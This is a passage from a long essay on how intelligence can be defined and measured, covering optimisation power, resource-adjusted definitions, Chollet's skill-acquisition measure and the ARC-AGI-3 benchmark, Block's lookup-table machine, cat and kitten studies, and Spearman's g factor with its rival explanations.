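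Measuring optimisation power still requires choosing what counts as doing nothing. If the default is a sleeping cat, a mouse might blunder into its paws one night in 1,024, so a deliberate catch scores 10 bits. If the default is a cat wandering at random, it might catch a mouse one night in 32, so a deliberate catch scores 5 bits. If the default is a barn with no cat, the probability of a catch is zero and the score is infinite.

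Modest goals also limit the score. A commenter on "Measuring Optimization Power" imagined an AI system whose only goal is to prevent a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The system can't score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a power plant around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone.

Legg raised a different objection in the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal: a tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible. Another commenter gave the example of a program that must output ten million identical binary digits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it. Many more strings of that length play as a pleasant song, so producing one scores fewer bits,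 although it is much harder.

Yudkowsky replied that people shouldn't confuse a problem's difficulty, the optimisation power exerted to solve it and the intelligence used. The string of identical digits looks easy because a person sees the short program immediately. He agreed that someone could choose a baseline in which obvious solutions are more probable, but said that this would bring the measurer's intelligence into the problem.

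This is a fair defence of optimisation power as a measure of results. The defence is less useful for defining intelligence, because the short program uses hardly any resources, and dividing its optimisation power by those resources makes its score even more extreme. Only the requirement to work across domains rules the program out, which is the least precise part of the definition.

### How to tell what a system wants

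The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour can look like the optimisation of some set of preferences. A stone in a field would have an enormous score if we assumed it preferred exactly the spot where it lies. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so improves predictions or, equivalently, shortens the description of what happens.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. If a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. But describing what it wanted also takes 30 bits, so assuming the mind exists saves nothing. Now suppose it takes 20 bits to say that a cat is after mice, and that knowing this saves 5 bits in describing each evening in the barn. After 100 evenings, the saving is 500 − 20, or 480 bits. A coin that always lands heads is easy to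 predict, but saying that it wants to land heads is no more useful than saying that it does.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes a similar view in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer can best understand it. The people living in a house do best to think of their thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if it is more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

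This works well in ordinary cases, but it makes the existence of a goal depend on the observer. *Measuring Optimization Power* accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to people, because it could predict their brains as it would predict a machine's moving parts. It would be strange if people lost their optimisation power, and therefore their intelligence, whenever such a mind observed them.

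Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) offers a more physical test. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even when disturbed along the way. A hunting cat passes because it changes course when the mouse does. The stone fails because it stays wherever someone moves it. This test is clearly better at identifying systems that have something like a goal, but a ball in a bowl also passes, because it rolls back to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl. Getting a number from the test also requires deciding which disturbances count and how to measure the two sets of states, which brings back the baseline problem.

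### Presidents and billionaires

A definition based on achieving goals can also give an absurd ranking of people. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

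Patel doesn't deny that these leaders are clever, but he argues that power depends mainly on having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, not because he is smarter than everyone else.

The same problem arises with money. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* observes that a gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals without making them any more intelligent. Physical strength, good looks, charisma and powerful friends also help. The definition's requirement of success in a *wide* range of environments doesn't exclude wealth, because a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, at any time from 1900 to 2020.

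These are strong counterexamples to the informal definition, but weaker ones to Yudkowsky's, which distinguishes power from intelligence. When a commenter complained in 2008 that nothing yet separated optimisation power from wealth and power, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation.

Patel briefly considers defining intelligence instead as something like skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. That would rank physicists above politicians, but it is another task-based definition, and someone could ask why rotating shapes should count for more than winning elections.

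Another response is to compare groups instead of individuals. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but argues that having many people like him helped Britain acquire a global empire. A reader replied that people pursue complex goals together, so communities with more collective intelligence will generally succeed at the expense of others, given the opportunity to use it. If so, success is an indicator of intelligence among groups, but still not a definition of it, because a group can also win through better land or greater numbers.

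### Dividing by the resources used

A president has an army, a treasury and a large staff, so dividing optimisation power by resources should lower a president's score considerably. A commenter objected to Yudkowsky that if intelligence were the ability to shape the world, cutting off a man's limbs would immediately make him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered similarly that the man would lose optimisation power, but that his limbs are resources, and intelligence is how efficiently he uses the resources he has.

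But the man's score would stay the same only if his power and resources fell in the same proportion, and there is no reason to expect that. The extreme case is an AI system that has excellent reasoning and plenty of electricity but cannot affect anything outside itself. Its optimisation power is zero, so dividing by its resources gives a score of zero.

The ratio also favours systems that do very little. With a large number of equally weighted outcomes, a single random guess scores about 1.4 bits on average. A system that tries 1,024 outcomes at random and keeps the best scores about 11 bits, or roughly 0.01 bits per try. A good planner that reaches a 20-bit outcome in 100 steps gets 0.2 bits per step, so if a step uses as many resources as a guess, the single guess ranks above the planner. If resources don't count, the best method is usually an exhaustive search, as the commenter Tim Tyler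 pointed out.

Dividing by resources also requires a common unit. Suppose two hunters each exert 10 bits of optimisation power. One uses an hour and 400 kilojoules, and the other uses four hours and 100 kilojoules. The first is four times as efficient with time, and the second is four times as efficient with energy. To rank them, someone has to decide how many kilojoules an hour is worth, which means weighting resources instead of tasks.

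Market prices don't settle this, because the value of an hour to the hunter depends on what else the hunter could do with it. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else the agent wants. A farmer who waits three hours by a mouse hole gives up three hours of work, whereas an idle cat gives up very little. By this measure, the cat looks more efficient than the farmer if both catch the same number of mice. The commenter also concluded that it never makes sense to care how efficiently an agent serves its ultimate goal, since the agent has nothing else to save its resources for.

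An estimate of Stalin's optimisation power depends on when we start counting his resources. As ruler of the Soviet Union, he had enormous resources, so his results per unit of resources may have been modest. But he was born a cobbler's son, and his rise to power was extraordinary compared with what he had then. Some of it was surely luck, since other ambitious people tried and failed. Yudkowsky's test would be whether Stalin reached the same goal from many starting points, but it can't be applied because his rise happened only once.

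### Giving everyone the same resources

A simpler approach is to compare systems with equal resources. Infotropism2 suggested comparing two systems with the same preferences and the same processing capacity per kilogram, so that if one exerts more optimisation power, it must be using its capacity in a smarter way. This avoids the arithmetic problems of dividing and, at least in principle, answers Patel's example, because a fair comparison between a president and a physicist would give both the same office.

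The definition also gives the right result for wealth. If a cat and a person each receive a billion dollars, the person can do far more with it, because money is useful only to someone who can work out how to spend it. That seems to reflect a real difference in intelligence.

The drawback is that the ranking can change with the resources allowed. If a cat and a person go into a dark barn with no equipment, the cat will catch more mice. If both can also use a hardware shop, the person will buy traps and probably catch more. The original example, in which the cat outranks the person, therefore already assumed that neither had equipment. Someone who prefers to allow the shop needs a reason other than that it makes people rank higher.

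Equalising also has a limit. A cat has claws and excellent hearing, and giving a person the same body would mean separating the person's mind from the rest of them. Anyone who wants to hold bodies equal must therefore say which parts belong to the intelligent system and which are its equipment.

### Counting only the computational part

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, tried to draw this line in his definition of intelligence, which Matuschak gives as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A strong arm helps its owner achieve goals, but not by computing anything, so it doesn't count as intelligence.

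The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar change to Legg and Hutter's definition, adding the word "cognitive" because he worried that readers might otherwise think a stronger agent was more intelligent. He thought the formal version already ruled this out, because an agent only sends instructions and even its body is part of the environment. A commenter on *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* said the formal version excludes wealth for the same reason, since having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world and the agent brings only its reasoning to each environment.

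Probably the best answer to the billion-dollar objection is that universal intelligence tests the same decision-making process in every environment, and hardly any of those environments contain the rich person's bank account. Stalin would likewise have to make decisions without the Soviet state in almost every environment.

The essay replies that the line between agent and environment is less obvious for humans, because reasoning depends on a physical body just as charisma and strength do. It also considers restricting intelligence to "mental" or "intellectual" abilities, but notes that those terms would then need definitions. "Cognitive" has the same weakness. If it means only "of the kind that intelligence involves", it doesn't help decide whether a cat's timing or a politician's charm should count.

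"Computational" is more informative, because there is a rough test for it. A part's contribution to a system is computational if a chip that receives and sends the same signals could replace that part with nothing lost. A chip could in principle replace the brain circuits that time a cat's pounce, but not the cat's claws, because signals alone can't do what claws do.

But this test counts as intelligence much that hardly anyone would call by that name. Yudkowsky mentions the medulla, the part of the brainstem that regulates breathing and heartbeat. By processing signals, it constantly contributes to a person's goal of staying alive. A defender of the test could exclude the medulla by counting only "higher" computation, but would then have to define "higher", just as "cognitive" needed a definition.

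"'Intelligence' vs. other capabilities and resources" also suggests a distinction based on plans. Intelligence helps an agent choose or develop good plans as well as carry them out, while money and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. Someone who becomes more knowledgeable and rational may therefore realise that a project is harmful and drop it, while becoming richer may only help them pursue it faster. The distinction captures an important part of why people value intelligence, but it is harder to apply to a cat. A cat chooses its next movement many times during a single pounce, so choosing the plan and carrying it out are almost the same activity.

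Knowledge is the most awkward case for these distinctions. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein because something in his head lets him think of actions that wouldn't occur to Einstein. A password is information, so the computational test doesn't exclude it as it does a bag of cash. Excluding all knowledge would go too far, since people usually count knowing a lot as part of intelligence. To treat the password differently, a definition would have to separate what someone happens to know from how well they can find things out.

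## Speed of learning new tasks

Under some definitions, intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, which excludes the village idiot's password. By these definitions, catching mice shows little intelligence in a cat, because the cat was born with much of what it needs to do so.

*General intelligence*, an entry for the AI reference site Arbital, makes the case by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. A human can look at a hive and a dam and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. A bee would be better than a human at building hives, and a beaver would probably be better than most people at building dams, but only the human can learn to do either without an instinct for it.

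The entry contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program that plans only within the legal moves of the board game Go. A general system with the same goal might learn that its opponent is a person, that tired people play worse, and that a phone call at night wakes them up. The entry acknowledges that people learn some things more easily than others, such as walking more easily than calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. It also allows for a mind that could learn as wide a variety of things as people do, but do them less well. Breadth and speed of learning can therefore vary separately, and a single score has to combine them.

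### Buying skill

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, turned this idea into a measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks.

Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but poor evidence of it in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with an ability that could have been used to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers used theirs to create it.

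This also bears on the complaint that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it. Chollet thinks they are right to stop, because they had been relying on an inference that holds only for humans. His argument is convincing for Deep Blue, but it would be an excuse if critics applied it to every machine without asking how the machine got its skill.

According to Chollet, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like in two ways. They can build in knowledge of the task, as the programmer of ANALOGY did in the 1960s to make it solve a type of geometric puzzle found in intelligence tests. Or they can add training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people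 who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Defining intelligence*. They reserve "intelligence" for the capacity to achieve *novel* goals, and argue that the usual ways of training and testing AI systems can be expected to produce artificial achievement or expertise instead. A pupil who passes an exam on material from class shows achievement, and a cat with ten years of practice in the same barn has expertise. The same score could reflect any of the three, depending on what the system had done before.

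### The terms of Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it was given. The measure has four terms besides skill:

- The *scope* is the range of tasks that count. Chollet is mainly interested in tasks within human experience.
- *Prior knowledge* is whatever the system already has that helps with the task, whether it came from evolution or from a programmer.
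- *Experience* is the relevant information the system receives while learning.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution neither the training nor the prior knowledge supplies. If the test only repeats the training, it is zero.

In outline, the credit for one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and a system's intelligence is its average credit over the scope, with each task weighted by how much people value it. The following example uses invented numbers. The last three quantities are shares of the information in a complete solution.

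| Mouse-catcher | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robot trained on thousands of barns | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Person who works out how to build a trap | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The cat catches far more mice than the person but scores only a quarter as high. Its inborn ability lowers its score in two ways, by leaving the cat less to work out and by increasing the divisor. The robot has no inborn ability, but its training covered nearly everything in the test, so it scores even lower.

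This corrects the absurd ranking without leaving mice off the list, but it would be hard to repeat with real numbers. Chollet measures information by program length, as Legg and Hutter do, so the scores are uncomputable and depend on a reference machine. Nobody has worked out how much of its mouse-catching skill a cat has at birth.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker calls skill-acquisition efficiency a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. Someone with severe amnesia might follow a difficult argument, find the mistake in it and remember nothing the next day. This person acquires almost no lasting skill, yet few people would call them unintelligent. Chollet's defenders could say that finding the mistake was itself a brief piece of learning. That is plausible, but "acquiring a skill" would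 then cover nearly any successful thought about something new.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's lookup-table machine is an extreme case of bought skill. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. The machine then works like this:

1. A judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark, and prints the next line.
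3. The judge replies.
4. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, prints the line after them, and carries on in the same way.

Block's machine would pass an hour-long Turing test without working anything out. Block concludes that it has about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He wanted to show that good behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behaviour.

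Legg and Hutter were willing to count such a table as intelligent, but it gets no credit under Chollet's measure because the programmers put the whole solution into it, leaving nothing to generalise to. Chollet gives a more modest example, a table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With enough samples, such a table could "solve" any video game for which someone can generate unlimited data. Adding entries makes it more skilful, but its ability to generalise beyond them depends only on its rule for judging similarity, which never improves.

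Block's machine still makes it hard to test for learning. Suppose an examiner gives a system ten unfamiliar puzzles and checks whether it improves. A large enough table could hold every possible sequence of ten puzzles along with a good learner's answers, including a few early mistakes, so it would appear to learn quickly. Chollet's definition excludes the table because it takes prior knowledge into account, but the examiner can't detect that knowledge from the answers and would have to look inside the machine or find out who built it.

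The verdict also depends on when we start counting learning. Suppose a clever learner fills in a table over many years, then stops learning and only looks things up. It acquired a great deal of skill if we count from the start of those years, but everything in the table is prior knowledge if we count from today. The same question arises for a forty-year-old, whose education could count as experience or as prior knowledge.

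### Kittens that grew up with rats

Even in cats, inborn ability is hard to separate from learning. Zing-Yang Kuo, a Chinese psychologist, wanted to rid psychology of the idea of instinct. Kuo (1930) raised some kittens alone, some with mothers that killed rats, and some in the same cage as a rat. He thought merely keeping kittens from seeing rats killed, as an earlier experiment had done, would reveal little about how to control or predict behaviour.

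Most of the kittens with rat-killing mothers became rat killers. About half of those that grew up alone did, but only a few of those that grew up with rats. Kuo (1938) recalls in *Further Study on the Behavior of the Cat Toward the Rat* that a kitten that had shared a cage with a rat from an early age played with and became attached to it. Such kittens tolerated rats even though they often watched other cats kill and eat them.

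*Zing-Yang Kuo and behavior epigenesis based on animal experiments* (Qian, Chen and Guo, 2018) quotes Kuo's conclusion that "kittens can be made to kill a rat, to love it, to hate it". His experiments are good evidence that upbringing affects whether a cat attacks, but weaker evidence against instinct. Kittens that grew up alone had nobody to copy, so those that killed must have been born with much of the ability. The stalking and pouncing could be largely inborn even if a cat learns what to pounce on.

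Kuo's results also limit what mouse-catching can indicate about which cats are more intelligent. A cat that treats rats as companions would come last in a rat-catching contest, but this would not be evidence that it is less intelligent. Catching rodents is evidence of intelligence only when the cats being compared had a similar upbringing.

Chollet's measure improves on the contest by taking upbringing into account. If two kittens become equally good hunters, the one that watched its mother hunt gets less credit because it had more relevant experience. But the measure gives no credit to a kitten that refuses to hunt, even though this kitten has learned something too. To measure how efficiently an animal learns a task, an experimenter must get it to attempt the task.

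The type of experience also matters. Chesler (1969), in *Maternal Influence in Learning by Observation in Kittens*, trained kittens to press a lever for food in response to a visual signal. Kittens that watched their own mother do it learned sooner than those that watched an unfamiliar female. Kittens left to trial and error never learned it. An examiner who offered only trial and error would have concluded that kittens can't learn the task. Chollet's formula accounts for this by averaging over different courses of training, but someone must decide which courses to include and how likely each one is.

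### Whose tasks, and whose prior knowledge?

Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and that people wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its scope had nothing in common with theirs. He therefore rejects universal intelligence as a goal for AI research. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is best on every possible problem, and Chollet adds that people are more specialised than they tend to think.

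One of Chollet's examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. With a small number of points on a flat map, people quickly find nearly the best route. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. He argues that people do better on the usual version because it resembles finding one's way around, which human brains evolved to do. People also handle two-dimensional puzzles very well, find three-dimensional ones harder, and effectively cannot handle four-dimensional ones.

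A supporter of cats could use the same freedom to choose a scope that consists of learning to catch unfamiliar prey by hand, in the dark. A cat that has only hunted mice would probably adapt to voles in a few nights, while a person might never catch one. Chollet would answer that the cat is using prior knowledge, which lowers its score under the formula. But people's talent for flat maps is prior knowledge too, and a full accounting would have to lower their score for it.

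Practical tests avoid having to account for prior knowledge by permitting certain kinds of it. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) relies on a stated list of priors meant to match those people have from birth or soon after, such as the idea that the world contains objects and that they can be counted. If everyone taking the test has these priors, nobody gains an advantage from them, and differences in score must come from something else.

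This is a sensible way to compare people with machines, because developers can give a machine the permitted priors. But the list isn't neutral. A list that permitted a cat's hearing and its sense of when to pounce would suit cats as well as this one suits people, and people would struggle to acquire what cats already had. Chollet uses the human list because he set out to measure humanlike intelligence, which is a good reason for a test with that purpose, but it means the scale is built around humans.

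### ARC-AGI-3

The latest version of the test is the best available example of the view in practice. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game responds to actions, and then plan. The games avoid language and outside knowledge. People can solve all of them, but no leading AI system scored as high as 1% when the test was released in March 2026.

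ARC Prize also counts actions, so that a system can't get full marks by trying everything. About 500 members of the public played the games before release. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those who completed it. Action counts fairly directly measure experience, one of the terms in Chollet's definition, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game.

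The scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 for the same model on the same partly private set of games. The results differ in the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information the model can keep from one step to the next.

| Harness | What the model can keep | Best score |
|---|---|---|
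| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed automatically | 99.9% |

Under the Standard harness, scores also depended on how much the model was set to reason, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, every setting scored at least 96.7%. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

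The earlier model had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history was condensed.

It is not obvious which harness shows the model's real ability to learn. ARC Prize says the two measure different things. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because it gives every company's model the same conditions. For comparing a model with a person, the Provider Adapter seems at least as fair, because the people who played the games kept their ordinary memories. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also do much worse. As with the hunter and the hardware shop, someone has to decide what counts as part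 of the learner and what counts as equipment.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. In its notes from the Standard harness, the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, and this may explain its efficiency.

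These figures don't show that Astra has a higher skill-acquisition efficiency than people do. They include its experience inside the games but leave out its training, which would count against it in Chollet's formula wherever it helped. They also leave out people's childhoods and evolutionary history. An outsider can count actions but would find it much harder to judge how much of a model's training, or of a person's life, was relevant to an unfamiliar game on a grid.

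### Practising for a test of learning

Once people know that a test exists, they can prepare for it. Chollet anticipated this problem and distinguished generalisation to situations that are new to the system from generalisation to situations that are also new to its developers. Only the second kind shows that the developers didn't solve the problem in advance, so he wants tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

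Keeping some games private helps. ARC Prize (2026) reports that a winning entrant in a contest on the same test found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results. The entry's best run had all of its extra machinery switched off. This is only one entrant's experience, but it suggests that doing well on the public games didn't guarantee success on the others.

Private games are less effective against preparation for the *format*. Suppose someone plays a thousand unfamiliar grid games in a year, each with hidden rules and a hidden goal. The next game is new, but the type of problem is familiar, and the player knows to press every button once and watch what moves. A high score still shows that this person learns such games quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they would learn cookery or Portuguese quickly. Learning grid games has become a skill of its own,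 and developers can use training data to improve a system at it, as they can with any other skill.

Harnesses raise the same issue. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%, according to its makers. They present the gain as intelligence that goes unused without a harness. That description is reasonable if the harness only supplies memory. But to the extent that its designers built in good ways of approaching this kind of game, they did some of the learning.

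Another experiment shows how hard it can be to divide credit between a model and its tools. ARC Prize let Astra run code in a sandbox, and the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. Because the model wrote these tools itself, they are evidence of learning rather than a substitute for it. ARC Prize nevertheless treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

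ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

Replacing a test once systems have mastered it keeps the tasks new and distinguishes Chollet's approach from a definition tied to a fixed list. But the designers of each new version still have to judge which unfamiliar tasks matter. If a system does well on one version and badly on the next, it may have lacked general learning ability all along, or the designers may have chosen tasks from a different part of the scope. To decide between these explanations, they would need some reason to think that a system that learns one kind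 of task well also tends to learn the other well.

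## Whether abilities go together or form no single ranking

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. This weakens the parity argument, because the choice of tasks hardly matters if people rank in nearly the same order on all of them. The opposing view is that intelligence is a collection of abilities with no common scale, so any single ranking depends on how someone chose to combine them.

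### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise in exact step, 0 means no such tendency, and a negative value means that people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between cognitive tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50. People with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills and memories and faster processing.

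Spearman's explanation was a single general ability, which he called *g*. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on a test is

score = a × g + s,

where *a* is the test's *loading*, meaning how strongly it depends on g, and *s* is everything specific to that test. If all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.6 would correlate at 0.48. Researchers work in the other direction, starting from a table of correlations and looking for the loadings that fit it best. The *g factor* they find accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's test scores. Part of the rest comes from narrower abilities that affect several tests, such as skill with numbers.

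Spearman later concluded that a test on any subject can indicate a person's g as well as any other test with an equally high loading. He called this the "indifference of the indicator".

The effect on the parity argument is easy to calculate. If two psychologists each choose *n* tests, with none in common, and every test correlates with every other at *r*, their totals correlate at *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.45, this correlation rises quickly as *n* increases.

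| Tests on each list | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

Two single tests often produce different rankings, but two long lists of tests produce largely the same ranking, whoever chose them. Real lists can match even more closely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

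This is probably the best answer to the parity argument for comparisons between people, because it doesn't need a privileged task. It also gives a reason to leave out tying shoelaces, if skill at it has a low loading. The problem with Boring's method of extending a definition through correlations was that psychologists might have started with tests of stalking and pouncing. If skill at stalking correlated strongly with vocabulary and arithmetic, they would still have arrived at much the same factor. If it didn't, they would have found two factors and had to decide which one to call intelligence. The finding also covers only *mental* tests, and someone had to decide which tests were mental before correlating them.

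The writer Scott Alexander compares intelligence to physical strength. Different measures of strength correlate, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another, even though strength depends on many muscles and nobody thinks it is a single substance. People can use the word without settling how much weight to give lifting relative to gripping.

The comparison with strength works well for people, but it also shows why ranking different species is difficult. An ant can carry many times its own weight but can't move a bag of flour. Whether it is stronger than a person depends on whether strength means the load or the load divided by body weight, and the correlation between people's grip strength and their bench press doesn't help us choose between those definitions.

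### Three explanations of the same correlations

Tests can correlate without any single ability behind them. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests would also correlate if they drew on overlapping samples of unrelated components. For example, a mind might contain 100 small components, with each test using some of them at random. A test that uses 64 components and a test that uses 36 will share about 23. If all the components matter equally, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 64 × 36, or 23/48, which is about 0.48.

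Spearman's model gave the same correlation for loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, and the match is exact on average. A test that samples a given share of the components behaves like a test whose loading on g is the square root of that share, and the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36 are 0.8 and 0.6. Correlations alone therefore can't show whether a mind has one general ability or a hundred unrelated components.

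Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006. In their *mutualism* model, abilities start out unrelated and help each other to grow. A child who reads better learns more mathematics from books, and a child who reasons better gets more out of reading. A simplified version with two abilities is

x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the levels that the abilities finally reach, and K₁ and K₂ are the levels that each would reach alone. A child with K₁ = 10 and K₂ = 4 ends up at 16 and 12, so the weaker ability gains more from the stronger one than it gives back. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 0.8. Without the mutual help they wouldn't correlate at all.

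Krakauer separates *psychometric* g, a statistical summary of test scores, from *psychological* g, a real capacity that causes the correlations. According to Thomson's theory and mutualism, a form of psychometric g exists but psychological g does not. Which view is right makes little difference for ranking people, since the totals agree either way, but it matters more for other creatures. If tests correlate because they draw on overlapping parts of the human mind, or because of how abilities support each other in human childhood, the same tests might not correlate in cats.

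### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a measurable capacity that operates across many domains would partly answer their objections to a single scale, but they doubt that one exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A system can be very good with one kind of goal and hopeless with another, so they think intelligence has an enormous number of dimensions.

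Vision is one of their examples. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, as people found when they tried to program computers to do it. This ability doesn't obviously belong with solving verbal puzzles, but leaving it out would exclude a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on. They give understanding speech, grasping things with five fingers and responding to emotions as further examples.

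They also argue that a single scale of intelligence makes people misjudge mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program label a photograph as something absurd by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot, and they point out that people also fall for optical illusions. If intelligence were one quantity, a mistake that no human would make might show that the program was far less intelligent than people. They call a mind with an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses a "strange intelligence", and expect AI systems to have such patterns.

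This case is weak where Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills are poorly correlated in people. That view is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of nearly 0.5, at least for the skills that standard tests cover. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on Gardner, because the disputed rankings involve cats and machines as well as people.

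Desmond and Haslam go further and describe intelligence as a label for a collection of separate traits that helped human ancestors thrive. The two archaeologists point out that these traits appeared at very different times. Human ancestors were making sharp stone tools around 3.4 million years ago, whereas writing is less than 10,000 years old. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but visible only to an observer in the right position.

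On this account, people call something intelligent when it achieves more than they expected. A ground squirrel that chews old rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur to hide its scent looks clever, while a squirrel that freezes in front of a car looks stupid. Yet both may be following rigid routines that usually keep squirrels alive. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it after losing sight of the target. They were doing this long before anyone noticed, but it impresses people who thought spiders couldn't.

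This convincingly explains why people call particular animals clever. It explains test scores less convincingly, because a child's vocabulary score stays the same when the examiner stops being surprised by it. Desmond and Haslam have a stronger argument about which traits occur together. In children, skilled tool use develops alongside planning, self-control and a grasp of number, so one is a good sign of the others. Sea otters also use tools, but that gives little reason to think they can count.

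### Mice, honeybees and primates

One of the best-known findings that abilities go together in other animals comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks that involved different senses, movements and motives. Performance on every task correlated positively with performance on the others, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. So some mice seem to be generally better learners than others. However, the better learners also tended to explore more, so the factor could partly reflect temperament.

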